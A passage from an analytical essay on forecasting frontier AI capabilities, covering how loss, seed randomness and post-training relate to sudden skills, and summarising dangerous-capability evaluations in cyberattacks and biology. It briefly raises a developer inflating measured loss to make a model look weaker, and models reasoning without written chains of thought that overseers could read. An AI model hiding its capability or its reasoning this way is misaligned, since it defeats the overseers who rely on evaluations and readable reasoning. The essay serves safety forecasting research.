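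Ivanov also tested the criticism that OpenAI's plot makes newer models look better at general prediction than they are, because it measures loss on code and recent models have trained on more code. He measured loss on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended. The three mixtures gave closely matching losses, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of mixture. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well, which is some reason for caution about a small test set drawn from one company's code.

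In the regression, loss and date together explain 90 percent of the variation in the scores. If the scores were spread evenly over 20 points, the typical error would be about 2 points, which is very good for a prediction based on two facts about a model. Some of that accuracy must come from fitting three constants to only 19 models, and the error for a new model would probably be larger. Still, an outsider who knows a model's loss and how recent its post-training is seems able to predict its general capability level fairly well.

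It is less clear what the date in Ivanov's formula represents, because it captures every improvement over those 18 months that did not show up in the loss. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but models may also have used more tokens per answer, or developers may have chosen pretraining data closer to the benchmarks. Restricting the sample to one developer changed the estimate noticeably, though it stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models like OpenAI's, especially if a limit on loss led every developer to look for gains elsewhere.

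He also gives an extreme case in which loss doesn't indicate capability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, yet it can be arbitrarily capable. No developer would build that model by accident, but one that wanted to look weaker than it was might find a subtler way to raise its model's measured loss. oaoage's list of Kaplan's objections includes a related weakness, that choices in training and test format can shift the measured loss.

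### What pretraining efficiency leaves out

An outsider who knows only the rival's loss efficiency is missing everything that post-training contributes. Converting that contribution into compute gives a rough idea of its size. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took about ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model. It scores 15 points higher in Epoch AI's data. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

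At those rates, o3's 18-point lead over GPT-4o on the public index is equivalent to using between 16 and 190 times as much pretraining compute. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year are equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 2.8 and 7.3 each year. Even the low estimates are too large to ignore, although the conversion is crude. The small Llama models' scores have wide margins of error, a one-point gain does not represent the same improvement everywhere on the index, and Meta increased only the number of parameters, which is not the best way to use extra compute.

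Suppose forecasters had put the outsider's crossing point at 10^28 FLOP of effective compute, based on models with the post-training of a year ago, and suppose cyberattack skill rises at the same pace as the general index. A year of better post-training would lower the crossing point to between 1.4×10^27 and 3.5×10^27 FLOP. The rival's effective compute is 3×10^27 FLOP, so a model that looked safely below the threshold could now be on either side of it, even though its predicted loss would still be 1.858.

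Cyberattack skill may well rise faster than the index. Developers already use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code, and an attack gives the clear signal of success or failure that this training needs. None of the loss data measures this skill separately, so the size of any extra gain is a guess.

Recent Claude models illustrate how poorly raw compute predicts capability when much of the progress comes from elsewhere. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less. These include models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is about ten times higher. Anthropic must be getting more capability from each unit of compute, but the two companies' losses are on different scales, so an outsider cannot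 tell how much of the advantage comes from pretraining. If most of it comes from post-training, an outsider who knew Anthropic's loss efficiency perfectly would still have underestimated these models.

The rival can also keep improving a model after declaring the run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nearly the same loss, so a prediction based on pretraining would have been identical on both dates. But the newer model scored 12 points higher on the public index, which is more than Ivanov's rate would add in a year and a half.

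## Why a skill can appear suddenly, and at random, while loss falls smoothly

Post-training accounts for much of the difference in skill between models with equal loss, but loss can also fail to track skill during pretraining. A model's loss may fall smoothly throughout a run while one skill appears within a small fraction of it. A second run with the same data, settings and compute may reach the same loss and never gain the skill.

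### A smooth total made of sudden steps

Predicting text takes a great many different skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this. They suppose that prediction breaks down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. They call these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's quanta of energy, because a model either has one or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more tokens than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The theory also assumes that usefulness follows a power law:

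p_k ∝ k^(-(α+1))

Here p_k is the share of tokens that the k-th most useful quantum helps to predict, and α is a positive constant.

If the sk 

ill frequencies are p_k = 1/(k·(k+1)), which is close to the power law with α = 1, then half the tokens need the first skill, a sixth need the second, and a twelfth need the third. Suppose that the loss on a token is 1 until the model learns the skill that token needs, and 0 afterwards. The loss on each skill's tokens then falls in a single step. Because p_k equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), most terms cancel when we add up the frequencies of the missing skills, and a model with the first n skills has an average loss of exactly 1/(n+1).

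| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

When the model learns its thousandth skill, the loss on the tokens that need it drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss drops by only a millionth. The average loss follows an almost straight line on logarithmic axes. For other values of α, Michaud and colleagues derive a reducible loss proportional to n^(-α).

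They connect the number of skills to scale with two further assumptions: every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, and a model must see a fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. In the toy example, learning ten times as many skills therefore takes ten times the parameters and about a hundred times the text, since the last skill is a hundred times rarer. That is a thousand times the compute for a tenfold fall in loss, or a scaling law with an exponent of one third. (Real exponents are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.08 in one family of language models.)

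The toy model also shows why average efficiency is a poor guide to when a single skill will appear. Suppose a rival's training text uses the thousandth most common skill ten times as often as everyone else's does. The skill moves up to about 316th place, so the rival needs about a third of the parameters and a tenth of the text to learn it. The compute needed falls by a factor of about 32, but the loss curve hardly changes. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a future capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. The outsider would need to know what is in the rival's data to do this.

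The theory works well on data designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 500 tasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 had an odd or even sum. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the total loss followed a power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the fall in the total loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the fall on the median task.

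Minniti and colleagues also let some skills depend on others. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by how often it comes up. The data can therefore change the order of learning. When a composite task came up about as often as the simpler task it built on, their networks learned the simpler one first. When the composite task came up five times as often, the networks mostly learned it first, by a more direct route.

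The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. So a smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden skills, but it is still unclear how many of a language model's skills appear suddenly.

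### What changes inside the model

A transformer contains attention heads, which select the earlier tokens that the model uses to predict the next one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some sudden gains coincide with a few heads learning which tokens to select. The study covered Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting point. It used copies of each version saved during training, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

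The four elementary skills were completing the second copy of a string, finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people was receiving something. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure that cannot produce a jump the way exact match does. This probability stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

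Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether attention caused the jump. They recorded each head's attention pattern in the copy of the model saved just after the jump, and imposed it on the same head in the copy saved just before. Doing this at once for the 16 heads where it helped most was enough to produce the skill one saved copy early. Copying a string, for example, required one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the token to copy. A model with only one of the two gains little, which may be why progress looks so sudden.

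The patch reached back only about 1,000 steps in a 143,000-step run, so it shows what was missing at that moment, but not that the skill could have come much earlier. The main tests also used only one prompt per skill, and performance on different prompts for the copying task jumped at different times. A test with many prompts could therefore show a fairly gentle curve even if the model learned each one suddenly.

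Artificial tasks gave some idea of why these attention patterns are hard to find. In one, the model had to predict each cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the row before. The models learned this easily when rows were short, but made no progress in 10,000 training steps when rows had 512 cells. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct cells, the models learned the task almost at once.

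A model can also make gradual progress while its score stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks slowly learned useful internal features before they suddenly mastered the whole task.

A skill that appears suddenly could still appear at a predictable loss, as Du and colleagues found for MMLU. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, checked this with four tiny transformers, from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. The models had to predict the paths of several moving points, each with its own label and rule of motion. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall which point it belonged to and resume that point's path. Larger models gained this ability after fewer training examples, but in one setting all four gained it at a loss of about 0.065. This loss is a squared error, so it isn't comparable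 with the losses of language models. In another setting, the smallest model gained the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, which is a large gap on this scale.

The same models learned to continue a path, once they had seen its next position, at a higher loss, just over 0.1. So what looks like one skill can have parts with different thresholds. Daniels and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-2 7B, an ordinary language model, when it had to translate between Spanish and English after two examples labelled only "X" and "Y". Its accuracy on the first word of the translation rose abruptly at around 50,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the second word was higher and improved more gradually. The difference disappeared when the labels were "Spanish" and "English". Before the jump, the model could already translate but had not yet learned to infer from the examples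 that it should.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Training involves randomness. A number called the seed sets the model's initial parameters and often the order of the training data. Daniels and colleagues compared one model of each size, so their result doesn't show how much the threshold would move with a different seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training many times and found the split between failing and successful runs mentioned earlier.

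| Skill tested | Models | Seeds per setting | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | 200 | All fail at the smallest sizes; two groups at many larger sizes |
| Counting in sequences of 60 after training on up to 30 | Transformers with 1 to 8 layers | 250 | Two groups; the failing group vanishes at the largest sizes |
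| Turning statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One group around 70% with 3 layers; with 6, most at 100% and some at 0% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |

In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared abruptly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, which seems to be the minimum capacity for the skill. Above that minimum, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher with one run per size would therefore probably see the breakthrough only at sizes where successes outnumber failures, well above the size where successes first appear. In the counting experiment, widening the model made success less likely over part of the range, although the successful runs kept getting better.

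Training a full language model 80 times would have cost too much. For MMLU, the researchers instead took a finished Qwen2.5 model, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent they all scored around chance or better. The failing runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects whether a run learned the format more than how much it knew.

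Zhao and colleagues still found the groups when they measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test put the chance of a single group producing such a pattern at less than one in a thousand. By contrast, the distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. Loss generally varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters. So even if the outsider could measure the rival's loss, it might not be able to tell a run that has the skill from one that lacks it.

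### What two groups do to a forecast

Suppose that at the rival's scale, one training run in ten produces a model that succeeds on 90 percent of the cyberattack tasks, and the other nine produce models that succeed on 10 percent. The mean success rate is 18 percent, though no model scores 18 percent. The median is 10 percent and the 95th percentile is 90 percent. An outsider who assumed a bell curve with the same mean and spread would put the 95th percentile at about 57 percent rather than 90.

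A percentile is also a fragile way to describe such a skill. If one run in 25 succeeded instead of one in ten, the 95th percentile would drop from 90 percent to 10 percent, although the danger would fall by only a little more than half. Stating the chance that the model belongs to the successful group is more informative.

Knowing the rival's average efficiency more precisely would not narrow this spread, because all ten runs have nearly the same loss efficiency, and their average efficiency at the attack tasks doesn't show which of the ten results the rival got. The outsider could estimate the one-in-ten chance by repeating the run itself, but if it did five runs, there is a 59 percent chance that all five would fail. It would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and no one will pay for 29 runs of 10^27 FLOP. A rival that could afford five runs and keep the best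 model would have a 41 percent chance of getting the skill.

### Whether this carries over to frontier models

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the rival's, and much of it from artificial tasks. There is good reason to think chance matters less at the frontier, because larger models gained the skills in these experiments more reliably. With the mixture that split runs of the smaller Qwen2.5 model into two groups, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did about as well as random guessing or better.

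Different models also seem to learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. They ranked the tasks by when each model reached a fixed accuracy, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81. Tasks that combined several operations usually came after their components. This order would help an outsider predict which skills should come next, but the models reached the same skill at different times. The order was also no longer consistent when the researchers set the accuracy threshold relative to each model's own best score.

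We shouldn't read too much into the reliability of larger models, because it concerns skills well within their reach. Copying a string, for example, is easy for a model with 410 million parameters but near the limit for one with 14 million. Models of every size have some skills near their limit, and the outsider is asking about a skill near the limit of a 10^27 FLOP model.

Results from somewhat larger models are inconclusive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three random seeds. Its average score over many tests varied by only 0.5 points, though its score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compared eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found large differences in test accuracy, even when every run saw the data in the same order, though perplexity and one common-sense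 test stayed fairly stable. The smaller variation in the first paper is partly due to averaging, and three runs would miss an outcome that occurs in one run in ten 73 percent of the time.

How much cyberattack scores vary between training runs depends largely on how many separate abilities the attacks require. If a set of tasks draws evenly on 100 independent abilities, and each ability appears in half of all training runs, the share of them that a model has would typically vary by only 5 percentage points, and so would its score. But if every attack requires the same ability, such as finding a few relevant lines in a very long record, scores would split into two groups according to whether the model has it. The experiments with long rows suggest that this kind of ability could be hard to learn and slow to appear, though nobody has tested this on real attacks.

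Post-training probably reduces the role of chance. A developer that wants a model to attack computers can test it, notice that an ability is missing and train for it directly. The developer may also be able to intervene before the main run. Baherwani and colleagues found that brief training on artificial sequences beforehand tended to make some skills appear earlier, although they tried only four seeds. A determined rival would therefore turn many of its unlucky runs into successful ones, making the skill more likely.

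## How dangerous skills have grown with compute and general capability

Copying strings and adding long numbers are stand-ins for skills that could do harm. Testers have also measured some of those skills directly, mostly in models that companies had released or were about to release. The results are easy to misread because people use the phrase "dangerous capability" for three different things.

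Dangerous capability can mean hazardous knowledge, practical skill or uplift. A model shows hazardous knowledge by answering exam questions about subjects such as pathogens or software flaws, and practical skill by completing tasks such as breaking through a test network from start to finish. Uplift is the increase in what a real attacker can do with the model's help. A model can have one of these without the others. It may know a great deal about viruses but be no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, and a model that can break through every test network may add little for attackers who already have good tools.

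### What developers' thresholds describe

Large developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Because this threshold concerns practical skill against real defended systems, no test score can establish whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined its High threshold for biology in terms of uplift, as meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats.

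Someone therefore has to judge whether test results fit the threshold's description. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It then tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

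This episode gives reason to doubt that thresholds can be predicted from compute. OpenAI presumably knew Astra's training compute and its own efficiency better than any outsider could, yet it says it reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after testing the model. It may have expected the result, but it published no forecast.

### Hazardous knowledge

General capability predicts knowledge better than it predicts the other parts of the problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 24 base models and 22 chat models a general capability score built from 14 ordinary benchmarks, much like Ruan and colleagues' main factor. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute. The paper then compared this score with results on tests of dangerous abilities.

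The table shows four of these tests. The three WMDP tests consist of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and in the Exploit test a model has to exploit flaws in small programs. (Ren and colleagues print the correlations with minus signs, because a higher score means a less safe model.) The last column gives an estimate of how much of the spread in chat models' results would remain among models of equal general capability. The estimate is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, and it assumes a roughly bell-shaped spread.

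| Test | Correlation, base models | Correlation, chat models | Spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Biology | 0.91 | 0.87 | 49% |
| WMDP Chemistry | 0.88 | 0.86 | 51% |
| WMDP Cyber | 0.86 | 0.87 | 49% |
| CyberSecEval 2 Exploit | 0.31 | 0.49 | 87% |

An outsider who knows a model's general capability can thus roughly halve their uncertainty about its hazardous knowledge, but can reduce their uncertainty about its exploit test score by only about an eighth. The exploit test's low correlation with general capability does not prove that exploitation is a separate skill. Ren and colleagues point out that a flawed test can also produce a low correlation, for instance if it has too little data to detect small improvements, and the models of 2024 were not good at attacking software.

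These figures come from past models trained with about 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, at least a hundred times less than the rival's run. They also depend on developers leaving hazardous text in the training data. If a developer filtered out biology the way Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, the resulting model would fall far below the trend line.

Some tests in *Safetywashing* measure how readily a model complies more than what it can do. More capable base models complied more often with HarmBench's cybercrime requests (a correlation of 0.50), but among chat models the correlation was only 0.07, because developers had trained them to refuse. A military laboratory can skip that training. An outsider should therefore ignore results that depend on refusals, or use tests run with the safeguards off.

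In biology, the gap between what a model knows and how much uplift it gives is especially wide, because making a pathogen takes laboratory work, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't test. OpenAI says its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, but this was a judgement about particular models and doesn't show how uplift grows with compute. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare people who attempt laboratory work with and without a model. Each trial would cover only one generation of models, so it would take several to show how uplift grows, and by then the early ones would be out of date.

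### Long tasks on a computer

A test of practical skill stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. METR instead measures how long a task a model can manage. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve that one can write as

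success rate = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is eight hours, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on two-hour tasks.

A model's horizon doesn't show how much its success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An outsider who knew the horizon exactly still couldn't say which group a particular attack would fall into.

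In January, METR (2026) estimated from a revised set of tasks that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old set. Only 5 of the new set's 31 long tasks have measured human completion times, and the others rely on estimates. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting for the resulting error might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Excluding the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent.

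The uncertainty has grown as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. METR has since labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

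For the newest models, METR has relied more on judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, and METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The evaluators had direct access to the models, which the outsider in our example lacks.

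Even when a time horizon is measured well, equal multiples of it can require unequal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the speed of the first increase would have predicted the second too early. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the same criticism of every measure of AI capability.

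Work outside the test suite is harder. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80 percent success, extrapolated from models' ECI scores, with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Differences in how the companies define a task may explain some of that gap. But if attacks on real organisations are as messy as research inside an AI company, a horizon measured on clean tasks could greatly overstate uplift.

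### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has produced the most complete public record of a dangerous practical skill. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50 percent, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.

AISI also calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, using a stricter success rate of 80 percent. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a year of growth gives 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5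 later scored well above both trends.

That narrow range of 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single model drove the estimate, but it covers only one source of error. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. In its larger simulations, models could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thought an even bigger budget would probably have helped, especially for recent models. So a larger token budget might move a rival's model from below a threshold to above it with no change in training compute.

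The larger simulations, called cyber ranges, require a model to carry out a whole attack on a network. In spring 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. The newer version did better than the one AISI had tested shortly before, so a model's skill can improve sharply between versions that share a name.

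AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a full attack, from planning to recovery from mistakes.

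| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | every completed run |

Depending on the measure, a comparison of the same two models could suggest that cyberattack skill had doubled, more than quadrupled, risen from no success to complete success, or not changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

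Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench but 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. On ExploitGym, a harder test, it scored 42.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra would be far above the outsider's 50 percent threshold on the original ExploitBench but below it on the other two tests.

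None of these results measures uplift. AISI said in May that its evidence did not show how these skills would carry over to defended real-world systems, and Zero Energy, though better defended, is still a simulation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since told organisations that, in its judgement, the progress of these models changes the risk they face (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

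### Which skills have sped up

Cyber skill is not the only thing to have broken its trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models that it had not used for the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On all three, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. (Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.)

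The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

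Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. That makes them good targets for reinforcement learning. A computer can also check whether a cyberattack worked, whereas a biology experiment may take days and fail for reasons nobody can identify. Cyber skill is therefore likely to speed up more than practical biology, and a general index such as the ECI would not show the difference. An outsider who had measured the relation between the ECI and cyber skill in older models could easily find that it no longer held for newer ones.

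### A skill with one weak step

Many harmful projects succeed only if several stages all succeed. If the stages are independent and each gets one attempt, the project's chance of success is the product of the stages' chances, as it was for the 20-step attack, so the project is no more likely to succeed than its least reliable stage.

If a model completes four stages of a five-stage project 95 percent of the time each, and the remaining stage only 5 percent of the time, it completes the whole project in 4 percent of attempts. Improving the four strong stages to 99 percent raises that to just 5 percent, while improving the weak stage alone to 50 percent raises it to 41 percent. The average success rate across the five stages rises by about 3 points in the first case and 9 in the second, so an index that averages the stages would make the second model look only modestly better.

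This is another reason a skill can stay low for years while general capability rises. The crossing point depends on how much compute the weakest stage needs, and a forecaster may not know which stage that is. The change on Zero Energy from no successes to success on every attempt would be expected if GPT-6 Astra had overcome a single weak stage. Steady improvement at every stage could also produce it, just as exact-match scores jump when accuracy on each token rises smoothly.

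Human attackers complicate this further because they can do the model's weak stage themselves. In the five-stage example, a person who always completed that stage would succeed 81 percent of the time with the model's help, compared with 4 percent for the model alone. A model can therefore score low on its own and still provide large uplift. Uplift is small if neither the person nor the model can do the weak stage. For a novice, skilled laboratory work might be such a stage, and better answers to written questions would then add little.

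### How earlier forecasts turned out

Before the models existed, several people predicted some of these results or described what fast progress would look like. Most of the predictions are about time horizons or coding, because few people have published numerical forecasts of attack skill.

| Source | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | 87% on a coding test by the start of 2026 | about 81% |
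| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 8-hour horizon by August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| AISI's trend, November 2025 | cyber horizons double every 8 months | 4.7 months, then faster |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | 12 hours by February; later models too hard to measure |
| *Think Fast*, 2026 | 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028 | probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026 |

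The two expectations from early 2025 were too high. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict how the best agents would score on SWE-Bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell about 6 points short. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. Greenblatt took this possibility seriously but did not firmly predict it. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third as long.

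The later forecasts were too low. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, but using it as one in November 2025 would have underestimated the following spring's models. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure to allow for a recent speed-up. Seven weeks later, Cotra thought even 40 hours was too low and guessed more than 100. METR's tasks are too short to test that guess properly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had covered more than half of the doublings predicted in January within weeks of that forecast.

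The largest forecasting miss concerns how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for safety because overseers often read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the forecast in *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 and put the time horizon without written reasoning at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, so even the low end exceeds the 2028 forecast more than a year early.

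Five cases are too few to show a lasting bias, and they aren't independent, because the same fast-improving models of 2026 made the last three forecasts wrong. But they show that careful forecasters have been off by a factor of two to four within about a year. Cotra's 20th to 80th percentile range spanned a factor of only 2.7.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) tried to predict from a small test what a model would do over many more requests. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of finding it, but a million requests would produce about ten such answers. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test request was to produce the behaviour, even when it hadn't yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added requests, which let them forecast behaviour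 over up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. Their method needs access to the model, and it predicts how often an existing model will do something rather than what a larger one could do.

### Trends by date and trends by compute

METR, AISI and Epoch AI all measured progress against release dates. A model released a year later usually has more training compute, but it also has better pretraining methods, better post-training, better software around it and often a larger budget for each task. The trend adds all of these together. One can write it as

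doublings per year = b·g + r

where g is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute per year, b is the number of times the horizon doubles for each of them, and r is the contribution of everything else. The outsider needs b, but the dated trend gives only the total.

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months equals 2.55 doublings a year. The table shows how much more effective compute a developer would need for a tenfold longer cyber horizon under three invented assumptions, with everything else held fixed.

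| Growth of effective compute per year | Share of the trend it explains | Doublings for each tenfold increase | Extra compute for a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | all | 2.55 | 20 times |
| 30 times | all | 1.73 | about 80 times |
| 10 times | half | 1.28 | 400 times |

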